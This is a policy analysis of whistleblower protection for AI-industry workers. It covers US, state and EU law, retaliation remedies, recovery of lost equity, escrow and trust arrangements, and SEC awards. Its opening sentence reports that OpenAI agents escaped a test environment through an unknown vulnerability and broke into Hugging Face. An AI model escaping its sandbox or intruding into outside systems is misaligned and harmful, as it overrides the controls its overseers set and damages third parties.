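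The danger is realistic, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had gotten out of a test environment by using a previously unknown vulnerability.

| Law or proposal | Does it cover Marta? | Does her warning count? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No, only employees with safety duties | Only if she has reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe | Unprotected |
| California, section 1102.5 | No, only employees | No, because she reports no violation | Unprotected |
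| New York, section 740 | Yes, if she works there | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Probably protected, since she told the company first |
| Federal law today | Only under laws on particular subjects | No, unless it involves something like investor fraud | Unprotected |
| EU directive and AI Act | Yes, if she works there | Only if she reasonably suspects a breach of the Act or its purpose | Possibly protected |
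| S. 1792 | Yes | Yes, because the company left the flaw open | Probably protected, if enacted |
| Defence-bill amendment | Yes | Probably, as its terms are nearly identical | Probably protected, if enacted |
| Great American AI Act | Uncertain | Uncertain | No protection unless enacted |

Small changes in the facts would alter several of these results. Even if the company calls Marta a contractor, California law presumes that she is an employee unless the company can prove otherwise. It may be unable to do so if it controls how she works or if testing models is part of its usual business. SB 53 could then protect her, as an employee with safety duties, if she reasonably feared a catastrophe. If the company had publicly promised to fix such flaws before further testing, section 1102.5 might also protect her for reporting a breach of its framework.

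S. 1792's second category is an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a security lapse that could let a *person* acquire advanced AI technology, by theft or other means. It fits Marta's case imperfectly, because a model that escapes on its own has not necessarily been acquired by anybody. Marta should argue, if she can, that the same flaw would let an outsider steal the model.

### Where to send a report

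New York has made the most direct appeal to AI workers. In September 2026, its attorney general, Letitia James, encouraged them to report unsafe conduct confidentially (Laguerre, *New York Opens Portal for Unsafe AI Reports Now Available*, 2026). They can report anonymously through her office's secure whistleblower portal (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). In November, James set up a unit to address harms from AI (Compliance Week, *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit*, 2026). The unit should make it more likely that someone with relevant knowledge reads the reports.

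The appeal invites reports of unsafe as well as illegal practices, but a worker who responds can sue only if they meet the conditions of section 740 or another law. The attorney general's portal is separate from the state's RAISE Portal, which opened on 10 November for AI companies to register.

California's SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to take reports of critical safety incidents from the public as well as from companies. But the law protects employees who report to the recipients it lists, which include the attorney general but not that office. An employee who wants the law's protection should therefore report to the attorney general, even if she also alerts the emergency office.

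The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, launched a whistleblower tool in November 2025. It accepts reports of suspected breaches of the AI Act in any official EU language. Whistleblowers can stay anonymous and still exchange messages with the office, which helps when a technical claim needs explaining. Using the tool doesn't give European employment protection to someone who works elsewhere.

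The US government has no equivalent channel for AI hazards, and S. 1792 would not create one. LawAI recommends a hotline or a designated office with experience handling sensitive AI information. Without one, Marta could send a detailed report to a member of Congress or a law enforcement agency whose staff can't test her claim.

### Wording for a statute's scope

A legislator could combine the broader parts of these laws in terms like the following.

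1. This Act protects anyone who learned of the danger through past or present work for the developer, paid or unpaid, or through access that the developer granted. It applies even if another firm employs or pays that person.
2. It protects a report that the person reasonably believes shows a violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger from AI to public health, public safety or national security. The developer need not have failed to respond.
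3. A court will ask what someone with the same information and expertise could have believed. The person's motive is irrelevant, and the harm need not be more likely than not.
4. The person may report to any public authority, any member of Congress, a lawyer, or anyone at the developer with power to investigate or act. The person need not tell the developer first.
5. A confidential report under clause 4 does not violate trade-secret law.

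Clause 1 needs a definition of retaliation that also covers unpaid testers. They have no job to lose, so the definition should include closing their accounts or ending their access because they made a report.

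## Making lost equity recoverable after retaliation

Even when the law protects a whistleblower's report, she has to prove that it led to the retaliation, and a court has to decide what she lost. Equity makes that decision much harder, because legislators wrote most retaliation laws with lost wages in mind.

### What the employee must prove

Ganz and Koch recommend a two-step test. The employee first shows that her report was probably a "contributing factor" in what the company did to her, meaning that it played some part, even if there were other reasons. The company can then win only by showing, with "clear and convincing" evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same without the report.

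The Sarbanes-Oxley Act uses this test. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that employees suing under that Act needn't prove that the employer meant to retaliate.

S. 1792, the U.S. Senate bill on AI whistleblowers, borrows the same test from an aviation safety law, but its drafting leaves two gaps. First, it applies the aviation law's burdens of proof to complaints to the Labor Department but doesn't repeat them for lawsuits. Second, its six-year time limit covers only lawsuits, and an employee can't sue until she has complained to the department and waited 180 days without a final decision. The bill sets no deadline of its own for that complaint, and the aviation law allows only 90 days, so an employee who relied on the six-year limit could lose her claim.

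Internal documents often decide these cases. Bio-Rad, a maker of laboratory equipment, fired its general counsel, Sanford Wadler, in 2013 after he told the board's audit committee about suspected bribery. The company called him hostile and erratic. A performance review was dated April 2013, but its metadata showed that it was created that July, more than a month after he was fired, according to the law firm Shearman & Sterling. A jury found that Bio-Rad would not have fired him if he hadn't reported his suspicions.

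### The disputed dismissal at OpenAI

Few employees will find a backdated document to prove retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch, and that she had also raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI says it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

The timing fits both accounts. A short gap between an objection and a dismissal is evidence of a link, but a colleague could have complained about her in the same weeks. A court would want to know when the complaint arrived, whether whoever decided to dismiss her knew of her objections, and how OpenAI had treated other executives accused of the same thing. The company holds most of that evidence. Even proof that she had discriminated might not settle the case, because OpenAI would still have to show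 that it would have dismissed her even if she had never objected to the launch.

She might also have to show that the law protected her objections. Employers can argue that safety staff who raise concerns are just doing their jobs, so Ganz and Koch want statutes to protect such "duty speech" explicitly.

No public evidence establishes that OpenAI retaliated, though Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, present the case as part of a pattern of silencing. The case is better evidence for their other point, that almost nobody could prove retaliation if it had happened.

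### What a successful employee can recover

S. 1792 would give an employee who wins a retaliation claim her job back with the same seniority, twice her back pay with interest, compensatory damages that include legal costs, and "any other appropriate remedy". Back pay is what she would have earned between the retaliation and the judgment. If she can't return to her job, courts may replace reinstatement with front pay, which covers a period after the judgment.

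Reinstatement is the normal remedy under Sarbanes-Oxley, although one judge called it "drastic", according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) Whistleblower Digest* (2013). It can take years. The electricity company Georgia Power eliminated the job of Marvin Hobby, a manager, in 1990 after he questioned whether the way it ran its nuclear plants met licensing rules. Eleven years later, in *Hobby v. Georgia Power Co* (2001), the U.S. Department of Labor Administrative Review Board ordered the company to take him back and restore his stock options and pension. He also received back pay and $250,000 for distress and damage to his reputation. The U.S. Court of Appeals upheld the award.

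Georgia Power had argued that Hobby's skills were out of date, that other managers wouldn't trust him and that his job no longer existed. The board replied that a dismissed worker's return shows colleagues that the law really does protect them. An AI company could make the first two arguments more forcefully. A researcher who had been away for two years would have missed several generations of models, and the company might not want someone who had just sued it to have access to its most sensitive systems.

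Reinstatement can also leave an employee short of equity. S. 1792 would restore her seniority but does not mention her old grants. If the share price has doubled, a new grant of the same dollar value would contain half as many units. A court should therefore restore the number of units she lost.

Damages under Sarbanes-Oxley cover "all relief necessary" to make the employee whole, including compensation for emotional distress, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX)* digest of court decisions. Lost equity fits more easily under that phrase than under "back pay", but S. 1792 does not include the phrase.

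Most successful complaints never lead to a court award. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department agency that investigates retaliation, recorded 891 outcomes in employees' favour in fiscal year 2023. Only 23 were findings against the employer and the rest were settlements, according to *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO. Clear rules on equity would therefore mainly affect settlement offers, because a company that expects a court to ignore lost equity has little reason to pay for it.

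### Does "back pay" include equity?

An employee can probably recover *vested equity*, but not as back pay, because she had earned it before she left. In January 2018, Gautam Shah, a finance director at the mobile-gaming company Skillz, forwarded a confidential business report to his personal email. He said he wanted to read it on his iPad. Two days after he forwarded it, Skillz fired him for "cause" and cancelled his 60,086 vested options. A jury found that the "cause" was a pretext.

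The amount he recovered depended almost entirely on the date the court chose for valuing the options. When he was dismissed, a tax valuation put Skillz shares at $1.12, which made his loss $41,032. Skillz listed on the stock market in December 2020. In *Shah v. Skillz Inc* (2024), the California Court of Appeal approved using the average share price over about three months after the lock-up ended, which produced an award of $6,694,000, 163 times the loss at the earlier valuation. The court reasoned that Shah could not have bought replacement shares in 2018, because a private company's shares had no ready market, and that using the earlier date would have let start-ups cancel options "with relative impunity".

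Shah also claimed that Skillz retaliated against him for asserting his right to the options, and he sought punitive damages and legal fees. He lost on these claims because they required options to be "wages" under California's Labor Code. The court held that options are not wages because an option is a right to buy shares, not a fixed or ascertainable amount of money.

*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites this holding as a reason to doubt that "back pay" includes equity. But Shah had not reported a danger, so the court did not decide what a whistleblower can recover. The court also distinguished options from restricted stock, which California's Supreme Court had described as wages in an earlier case. RSUs, which promise shares at a later date, fall somewhere between the two.

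Shah's award did not include unvested equity, because his contract ended his right to it when he left. The Tenth Circuit's decision in *Greene v. Safeway Stores, Inc.* (2000) supports the opposite result. A jury found that Safeway, a supermarket chain, had discriminated against Robert Greene because of his age when it fired him at 52. He had 250,000 vested options and about as many unvested ones. He had to exercise the vested options within 95 days, and he soon sold the shares to pay about $850,000 in tax and cover his living costs.

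Greene's expert calculated that if Greene had stayed until his planned retirement in 1995, his vested options would have earned him over $3 million more and his unvested ones over $1 million. The jury awarded $4.4 million for both. The court upheld the award because the options were part of his pay and Safeway had taken away his choice of when to exercise them.

Age discrimination law doubles unpaid wages when an employer breaks it wilfully, but the court refused to double the $4.4 million. It considered the sum "more like front pay" because nobody could have known before the trial when Greene would have exercised his options. Safeway pointed out that using the share price from two weeks earlier would have reduced the award by $842,000.

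The trial court in Wadler's case doubled an award that included stock. The appeals court upheld his $2.96 million in back pay and stock compensation but struck out the doubling, according to the ABA Journal's *Former general counsel's award of nearly $8M upheld*. The National Law Review explains that it did so because Wadler had not reported to the SEC before Bio-Rad fired him. The decision therefore gives no guidance on whether courts can double stock. S. 1792 would avoid Wadler's problem by also protecting internal reports.

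On this evidence, a whistleblower can probably recover unvested equity that would have vested before the judgment, but it is uncertain whether a court would double that amount.

*A missed share sale* is the hardest loss to fit into back pay, because the company has withheld a chance to sell rather than a payment. The closest precedent comes from Delaware, where courts have compensated shareholders who were wrongly prevented from selling. As the California Court of Appeal notes, those courts used the highest price the shares reached during a set period. But those shareholders had a contractual right to sell, and someone the company didn't invite to a tender offer may not have one. S. 1792 could help because it forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment" as well as employment. Even then, the loss would count as ordinary damages, which the bill does not double.

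### Two years of back pay on a $557,000 package

Helen, a hypothetical engineer, earns $557,000 a year, the median that Ganz and Koch give for Anthropic engineers. Half is salary and half is equity. Her company fires her for making a protected report when its shares are worth $100. Two years later, when the shares are worth $200, a court rules in her favour. Over those two years she would have earned $557,000 in salary, and 5,570 units would have vested.

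| What the court counts | Back pay | Award after doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Salary only | $557,000 | $1,114,000 |
| Salary, and equity at $100 | $1,114,000 | $2,228,000 |
| Salary, and equity at $200, without doubling the price rise | $1,671,000 | $2,785,000 |
| Salary, and equity at $200 | $1,671,000 | $3,342,000 |

Suppose the company also kept her out of a tender offer at $250 a share, in which she would have sold 2,000 shares she already owned. Those shares are now worth $200 each, so she has lost another $100,000. This brings her total loss to $1,771,000. If the court counts only salary, even a doubled award covers 63% of that loss.

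Courts normally deduct what the employee earned elsewhere, as the board did with the roughly $210,000 that Hobby earned by 1999. If Helen found a job paying $200,000 a year, her lost salary would fall to $157,000 and the doubled award to $314,000, or 23% of her remaining loss of $1,371,000. Gitau and colleagues write, without showing a calculation, that existing remedies may cover 20–30% of the real harm. This example suggests that the figure is plausible for someone who finds other work while the share price rises.

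### The July 2026 proposals

Gitau and colleagues, writing for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank, mainly propose adding "equity or equity-like compensation" to the back pay that S. 1792 doubles. This would settle whether unvested equity counts, but not which day's share price to use, and Shah's case shows how much the choice of day can matter. Sayidali and colleagues also want a sentence that explicitly names equity clawbacks as retaliation, which would help employees whose vested shares a company cancels.

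The second proposal would presume that any adverse action within 90 days of a report is retaliation, unless the employer shows otherwise. California has a similar rule. The presumption would have helped the OpenAI executive, who was dismissed within weeks, but only if the law protected her objections. It adds less than it seems to, because close timing is already good evidence that a report was a contributing factor. It also does little for equity, since the next tender offer or annual grant may be many months away and a company could wait until the 90 days have passed.

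Interim relief would let a court keep the employee in her job while the case continues, so that her equity keeps vesting. Gitau and colleagues would copy a California rule under which a labour official asks the court for the order. Ganz and Koch would let the whistleblower apply for the order herself and keep it in force during an appeal. Their version is better for an employee who is still waiting for an overworked agency to reach her case. The aviation law behind S. 1792 already lets the Labor Department order reinstatement before its final decision, but a federal appeals court refused to enforce such an order in 2006. Congress should therefore expressly give judges this power.

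Accelerated vesting would replace front pay by giving the employee the units that were due to vest after the judgment. Gitau and colleagues compare the incentive to an SEC award but offer no wording. If Helen had two more years of vesting left, she would receive another 5,570 units, worth $1,114,000 at $200 each, without working for them.

The last proposal is a civil penalty of up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each violation. Gitau and colleagues argue that a $600,000 award means little to a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock pay. They are right, but so does Helen's largest award, which is less than 0.06% of that sum. Including equity in an award compensates the employee but does little to deter the company. A 1% penalty on OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13 billion would have been about $130 million. Managers could also face penalties of up to $10,000, and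 prison for deliberate retaliation. The maximum prison sentence would be five years in "aggravated" cases, which include any in which the victim had reported a substantial and specific danger, as most of the people S. 1792 is meant to protect would have done.

### Windfalls and poor performers

The strongest objection to these proposals is to doubling. A colleague who stayed at Helen's company would have earned $1,671,000 over the same two years, half of what Helen could receive. Much of the difference comes from a rise in the share price that other people's work produced. Large awards might also lead employees to sue over weak claims, or companies to settle them.

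Doubling helps deter retaliation, because many victims never sue and a company that pays only for proven losses can still come out ahead. But deterrence doesn't require doubling the price rise. In the third row of the table, Helen receives the full price rise once and double what the company owed her at the price on the day it fired her. Congress could also follow the age-discrimination law and double awards only for wilful violations.

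The other worry is that an employee who expects to lose his job could report a danger first and then blame the report for his dismissal. The 90-day presumption would make this more tempting. He would still need a reasonable belief in the danger, and the company could defeat the claim with records from before the report, such as poor reviews or a written warning.

A well-run company should have records of why it dismissed someone, but a fast-growing one may have a good reason and little documentation to prove it. Under the clear-and-convincing standard, it could lose a case it deserved to win. That stricter standard is still reasonable because the employer controls the evidence. The presumption of retaliation is harder to defend. It could require the company only to produce evidence of another reason for the dismissal, and leave the final burden of proof unchanged.

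### Punishing agreements that discourage reports

All these remedies come after someone has reported a danger and suffered for it, but SEC Rule 21F-17 applies earlier. It forbids impeding anyone from communicating directly with the SEC about a possible securities law violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. An agreement can violate the rule even if nobody obeys it, so the SEC doesn't have to find an employee who stayed silent because of it.

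By November 2024, the SEC had brought 32 cases over attempts to impede reports but only five over retaliation, according to the GAO. It brought 11 of the 32 in fiscal year 2024, a record. The largest penalty was $18 million. The rule against impeding reports also applies to private companies. In 2023, the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 for exit agreements that made staff give up whistleblower awards.

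In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate the company's agreements under this rule. They alleged that the non-disparagement terms made no exception for reports to the SEC, that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that staff had to give up their right to whistleblower awards. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers. No SEC penalty or other public finding against OpenAI is known to have followed. That doesn't show the agreements were lawful, because the SEC can close an inquiry without announcing it.

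The GAO's March 2026 findings support the idea behind the rule. Most of the specialists it interviewed said that unclear or overly broad agreements discourage reports even when a court would not enforce them, because employees may not know that. Some added that the cost of legal advice also deters people. The GAO spoke to only four agencies and six organisations, chosen for their experience, so its report explains how such agreements deter people but doesn't measure how many stay silent.

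The rule has limits as a model for AI. It protects only communication with the SEC about securities law, so it wouldn't cover a report to another agency about a dangerous but lawful model. The SEC can fine a company and ask a court to order changes, but it told the GAO that it can't reverse a dismissal. Gitau and colleagues would extend the idea to every report that S. 1792 protects, forbidding agreements that employees "could reasonably" understand as restricting such reports, which would cover vague clauses as well as explicit bans.

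### Wording for the remedy

A statute could combine the most useful of these rules as follows.

1. Retaliation includes cancelling, reducing or delaying equity, and excluding a person from a share sale.
2. An employee who shows that a protected report contributed to the retaliation will win unless the employer proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. This rule applies before every agency and court, and the employee has at least one year to complain.
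3. The employer will restore any cancelled equity and issue every unit that would have vested by the date of judgment. It may pay cash instead only if the employee agrees.
4. The employer will also pay twice the lost salary, after deducting other earnings, and the value that the units in clause 3 which had not vested had on the date of the retaliation.
5. An employee whom the employer excluded from a share sale may sell it the same number of shares at that sale's price.
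6. Once an agency or court finds reasonable cause to believe that the employer retaliated, vesting and access to share sales will continue until the final decision. If the employer wins, the employee will return what she received under this clause.
7. An employer may not propose or use an agreement that a reasonable person could read as restricting a protected report, whether or not it deters anyone.

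Helen would receive the $2,785,000 in the table's third row, plus $100,000 for the missed sale, before any deduction for other earnings. Clause 3 also avoids most of the argument over dates, because the employee receives the units themselves. In Shah's case, the loss could be anything from $41,032 to several million dollars, depending on the dates used.

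## Holding equity in escrow or trust, or making vesting irrevocable

Courts order remedies only after a whistleblower has won her case, which can take years. Until then, whoever controls the shares has the advantage. A private company usually keeps its own register of shareholders, so it can cancel a holding by changing an entry. Even if its contracts forbid this, the whistleblower has to sue to get the shares back.

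Three arrangements could mean that the company, rather than the employee, has to sue. In an *escrow*, an independent party holds the disputed shares and releases them only on conditions set in advance, so neither side controls them until someone rules on the dispute. In *standing custody*, a trustee holds all shares from the day they vest, before any dispute exists. *Irrevocable vesting* needs no third party, because the company permanently gives up its power to reverse vesting.

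No frontier AI company is publicly known to use escrow, trusts or irrevocable vesting to protect whistleblowers. Gitau and colleagues' proposals for S. 1792 don't include an escrow or trust. A company that wanted one would have to adapt tools from mergers, pensions and executive pay.

| | Escrow of disputed shares | Standing custody | Irrevocable vesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds title? | An escrow agent, usually a bank, once a dispute starts | A trustee, for the employee's benefit | The employee |
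| Who votes? | The employee votes vested shares; nobody votes unvested units | The trustee, as the employee instructs | The employee |
| Who instructs the holder? | Both sides jointly, or a court | The employee alone | There is no separate holder |
| What triggers release? | A settlement, a ruling, or the company's failure to file a claim in time | The employee's request, or a sale | Completing the required service |
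| Who decides disputes? | A court, or an arbitrator if both sides agree once the dispute has begun | The same | A court, if the company sues |
| Who pays? | The company | The company, several years in advance | There is almost no running cost |

### Escrow of disputed shares

The buyer of a private company often puts part of the price in escrow with a bank for a year or more, in case the sellers' statements about the business prove false. If the buyer makes no claim by the deadline, the bank pays the sellers. Otherwise, the bank keeps the disputed amount until both sides sign payment instructions or a court rules.

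A whistleblower escrow should have the same deadline. If the company thinks a departing engineer stole trade secrets, it might have 60 days to file a claim, and if it didn't, the agent would release her shares. Without a deadline, the company could keep them frozen indefinitely, which would hurt her almost as much as canceling them.

The buyer and seller in a merger agree on an escrow while both still want the deal, but a company that has just fired someone has no reason to agree to one. The company must therefore commit to the escrow beforehand, in its equity plan. Merger escrows mostly hold cash, whereas an employee's escrow would hold shares, which can lose half their value during a dispute. The escrow agent should therefore be able to sell vested shares in a tender offer if the employee asks, and hold the proceeds.

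Escrow is most useful for unvested units, which would otherwise lapse on dismissal. An employee who already owns her shares is better off keeping them while the company tries to prove its claim.

### Standing custody by a trustee

An employee stock ownership plan (ESOP), a type of American retirement plan, already places company shares with a trustee, who holds them for the staff and has a legal duty to act in their interest. In private companies, staff usually direct the trustee's vote only on major events such as a merger. But to get their tax advantages, ESOPs must follow pension rules that limit yearly contributions to a small fraction of what many AI engineers receive in equity. ESOPs may also pay out years after someone leaves, which does little to help a person who has just lost her salary.

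A company could instead set up an ordinary trust for shares on which employees have already paid tax. The trustee would become the registered owner, but only the employee could tell it to vote, sell or hand over her shares. If the trustee submitted sale requests for hundreds of employees at once, the company would also find it harder to leave one critic out of a tender offer.

Employees can't set this up alone, because moving shares into a trust counts as a transfer, which normally needs the company's consent.

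The trustee must also be independent. OpenAI controlled the manager of the company that held its staff's profit units, so the separate company did little to protect staff. A trustee that management chooses and pays has a similar reason to please management. It would be better to appoint a trust company that does no other business with the AI company, and to let current and former employees approve the choice. Only a court should be able to remove the trustee early.

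Once a company goes public, an ordinary brokerage account offers much of the same protection, so standing custody is most useful at companies that are still private, such as OpenAI.

### Irrevocable vesting

Irrevocable vesting is the easiest of these arrangements to set up. The company only has to add a non-forfeiture term to its equity plan and give up the power to change that term without each holder's consent.

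Irrevocable vesting alone leaves the company in control of the share register. If the company cancelled the shares anyway, the employee would have a strong case but would have to sue. Adding a trustee to hold the shares removes that problem.

A company can give up its power to take shares back for misconduct without employees losing a tax advantage. Employees can normally postpone tax on shares while they face a "substantial risk of forfeiture", for example because they must keep working to earn them. But under the US Treasury regulation in Tax Notes' *Sec. 1.83-3 Meaning and use of certain terms*, a duty to return shares after dismissal for cause or for committing a crime doesn't count as such a risk, so it doesn't postpone the tax.

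### Why protection from creditors can bring an early tax bill

Tax is a bigger obstacle for equity that the company has promised but not delivered. An RSU is normally an unsecured promise, and the employee owes no income tax until she receives the shares. But under Tax Notes' text, assets set aside from the company's creditors, "for example, in a trust or escrow account", count as property. Groom Law Group (2022) explains that an employee generally owes tax on such property once she can transfer it or no longer runs a substantial risk of forfeiting it.

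Being unable to sell shares doesn't usually postpone the tax on them. In an example from the IRS's *Property Transferred in Connection With the Performance of Services Under Section 83* (2014), an officer uses an option to buy shares during a six-month lock-up and owes tax when he receives them, even though he can't sell them yet.

Suppose an engineer has met the service requirement for $1 million of shares she hasn't received yet, and her company puts them in a trust that its creditors can't reach. At a 45% tax rate, she would owe $450,000 on shares she might not be able to sell for years. If she later forfeited them, she could claim a loss, but that would only reduce her taxable income, which might not help much if she had no salary.

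Executives face a similar choice when a company defers their pay. *The Rabbi Trust* explains that setting the money aside can leave them with a tax bill before they receive any cash. If the company doesn't set it aside, they may not be paid if the company becomes insolvent or new managers refuse to pay.

The usual compromise is a rabbi trust, named after a congregation's arrangement for its rabbi. According to Thompson Coburn (2020), the congregation paid irrevocably into a trust that would pay out only when the rabbi died, became disabled, retired or left the job. Until then, the rabbi couldn't pledge the assets, and the congregation's creditors could still claim them. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) ruled that the rabbi owed no tax when the money went in.

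A rabbi trust would suit many whistleblowers, because they have more reason to fear that managers will withhold their shares than that the company will fail. Exposure to the company's creditors also matters little while the trust holds only the company's shares, which would probably be worthless in a bankruptcy anyway because shareholders are paid last. That exposure matters more if the trustee has sold the shares and is holding cash.

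The trust can't protect employees by paying them sooner as the company's finances fail, because CCH's *Rabbi Trusts* lists having no such trigger as a condition for a valid trust. In one arrangement the IRS considered, the trustee had to suspend payments after any written allegation that the company was insolvent, and could resume them only after finding that it was not. Hostile managers could use such an allegation to delay payments, so the trustee should have a short deadline for checking it.

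The company must also write the terms before a dispute begins. Section 409A of the tax code makes deferred pay taxable at once unless the plan meets certain requirements, according to Church Law & Tax's *In re Worldcom, Inc. 2007 WL 896823 (S.D.N.Y. 2007)*. For example, the plan must fix in advance when employees will be paid. Any dividends or interest the escrow earns will normally be taxed each year, so the agreement should say who pays that tax.

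In 2017, Congress created another way to delay tax, section 83(i). It lets eligible employees of private companies postpone income tax on their shares for up to five years, but not payroll taxes, according to the IRS (2018). Groom Law Group explains that the shares must stay in escrow until the employer has recovered the income tax it has to withhold. The employer may take enough shares out of escrow to cover that tax. This shows that escrow can work for employees' private-company shares, although here it is meant to secure the tax rather than protect the employee.

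Few AI workers are likely to benefit from Section 83(i). It generally excludes executives and highly paid officers, and Blank Rome's *IRS Notice 2018-97* explains that the company must grant equity with the same rights to at least 80% of its employees. Pillsbury says that employees can't use it if the company bought back shares in the previous calendar year, with a limited exception. OpenAI bought about $7 billion of its own shares in August 2026, so its employees will probably be ineligible in 2027.

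### An employee with $5 million at stake

Joan, a hypothetical engineer at a private AI company, has 2,000 vested shares and 3,000 unvested RSUs. Each share is worth $1,000, and the RSUs vest evenly over the next three years. She reports a hazard to a public authority, and the company dismisses her. A court takes 18 months to rule on whether the dismissal was retaliation.

Before Joan made her report, the company had adopted four terms:

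1. An independent trustee holds all vested shares, and the company has no power to cancel them.
2. When the company dismisses anyone, six months of unvested units vest at once and the company pays their value in cash. The only exception is for a person whom a court has found to have committed a crime against the company or stolen its secrets.
3. If the person made a protected disclosure in the previous two years, her other units do not lapse. The company puts shares to cover them into a rabbi trust.
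4. If she wins, the trustee releases the shares that would have vested by the date of the ruling and returns the rest, unless the court orders otherwise. If she loses, the company gets them all back.

| Joan's equity | Value at dismissal | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 vested shares | $2,000,000 | Safe from cancellation at once |
| 500 units due in the first six months | $500,000 | Safe at once, in cash; about $275,000 after 45% tax |
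| 1,000 units due in the next 12 months | $1,000,000 | Waits for the ruling |
| 1,500 units due after the ruling | $1,500,000 | Lost, unless she gets her job back or the court awards future pay |

Joan can count on equity worth $2.5 million before tax, and she would receive another $1 million if she wins. Without these terms, all $3 million of her unvested units would lapse on the day the company dismissed her. Her claim to the other $2 million would depend on her contract.

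The second term would also benefit people the company dismissed for poor work. That would cost the company money, but companies often pay severance in such cases, and Joan would get the money without having to prove anything. According to the IRS, a promise to speed up vesting after dismissal without cause doesn't normally make the tax due earlier, unless dismissal was likely from the start. The third term gives little to someone who reports a danger just to save their job, because those units lapse if the employee loses the case.

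The tax treatment of the third term is less certain because Joan no longer has to work for the units but could still lose them in court. The company should therefore seek an IRS ruling before adopting the term.

### Paying for rent and lawyers

Joan's $275,000 would cover 18 months of living costs at $10,000 a month and leave $95,000 for legal fees. Legal fees in retaliation cases commonly range from $20,000 to $200,000, according to AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants*.

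Without accelerated vesting, she could try to borrow the same amount against her vested shares. At 8% simple interest, the loan would cost her $33,000 over 18 months. Her shares would still cover the debt even if the share price fell by 80%. But she would normally need the company's consent to pledge them, so the equity plan should give that consent in advance. She should look for a loan that gives the lender no claim on her other property. She couldn't use the units in the rabbi trust as security because, according to Thompson Coburn, a right to transfer deferred pay makes it taxable immediately.

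Grants can help people who have no shares. AIWI lists three organisations that fund AI whistleblowers. Two of them, Psst.org and The Signals Network, can pay living expenses during legal proceedings, but typically not long-term living costs. The third, LASST, pays only legal costs and prefers to pay them after a whistleblower has incurred them, according to AIWI, so she may need savings or a lawyer who will wait for payment. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund* marked LASST's fund as inactive in April 2026, so applicants should check whether it is still open.

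All three organisations decide case by case, so an employee may not know before reporting whether she will get a grant. A contractual right to six months of vesting is more useful to someone still deciding whether to report.

### Risks that custody leaves in place

A trustee can keep shares safe from the company but can't find a buyer or keep the price from falling. Andrew Ho, the former OpenAI researcher who couldn't sell his shares before a listing, told Roytburg that they were a "huge proportion" of his net worth. He thought OpenAI's valuation could plausibly fall by 50% after the listing, which would cut the value of his shares from roughly $700,000 to $350,000, whether he or a trustee held them. If the price of Joan's shares halved before the ruling, the units she was waiting for would be worth $500,000 instead of $1 million.

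Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 over the dangers of AI. He had worked there for four months and had no vested shares to protect, because his equity wouldn't have started vesting for another two months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Acceleration on dismissal wouldn't have helped him, because he resigned. If his equity had vested monthly over four years from his first day, he would have kept a twelfth of the grant. Companies can choose to remove the waiting period, as OpenAI did.

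Leaving without equity made it easier for Coxon to argue that he was sincere. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios, although he still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. By contrast, a trustee who protects Joan's vested shares also preserves her conflict of interest, because her warning could lower their value.

Selling some shares would reduce this conflict. At a listed company, Joan could instruct a trustee to sell a fixed number each quarter. She would have to give this instruction before she learned of any danger, because the law restricts trading on inside information. At a private company, she would have to wait for a tender offer.

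A company could also pay the people who assess its models' risks in cash instead of equity. The main argument against this is that a warning is more convincing when the person giving it stands to lose a lot of money, and that colleagues may trust evaluators more when the evaluators are paid like everyone else. But most risk assessments never become public warnings. For the few people who decide whether a model is safe to release, cash is probably better, because it removes a financial reason to approve a dangerous one.

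## How the SEC pays whistleblowers

The SEC pays whistleblowers for information, whereas custody and accelerated vesting can only limit what they lose. It pays these bounties, which it calls "awards", under a program that Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. When a tip leads to a successful case, the whistleblower gets a share of the money the SEC collects.

Suppose Ruth's company is about to sell shares and tells investors that users can't make its new model carry out cyberattacks. Ruth has test results showing that they can.

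### From tip to payment

Ruth starts by filing a form online or by post, declaring under penalty of perjury that the information is true as far as she knows. The SEC accepts tips about a violation that is "about to occur", so she needn't wait until investors have bought the shares. If she first contacts the SEC informally, she generally must file the form within 30 days to remain eligible for an award for that information. She should also report to the SEC in writing before her employer finds out, because the program's own ban on retaliation protects only people who have already done so.

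A whistleblower's information must be original. *Other definitions*, in the government's online copy of federal regulations (the eCFR), defines this as information that comes from her own knowledge or analysis and that the SEC doesn't already have from someone else. Analysis of public material counts if it reveals something not generally known, so an outside researcher who shows that a published safety claim is false might also qualify.

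A whistleblower must also come forward voluntarily. If the SEC, Congress or another federal authority asks her about the subject first, she normally can't receive an award, even if she was free to refuse to answer. Investigators may contact staff quickly after a well-publicised incident, so an employee who waits may become ineligible.

Ruth may tell her company first. If she sends the SEC the same information within 120 days, the agency treats her tip as if it had arrived on the day she reported internally. She can also get credit for what the company finds and passes on to the SEC because of her report.

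A lawyer can file Ruth's tip anonymously. The lawyer checks her identity and keeps her signed form. If the SEC suspects she lied and asks for the form, the lawyer must hand it over within seven days. When whistleblowers do give the SEC their names, it keeps them confidential, but it may have to reveal a name to a defendant in court. Ruth must give the SEC her name when she claims an award.

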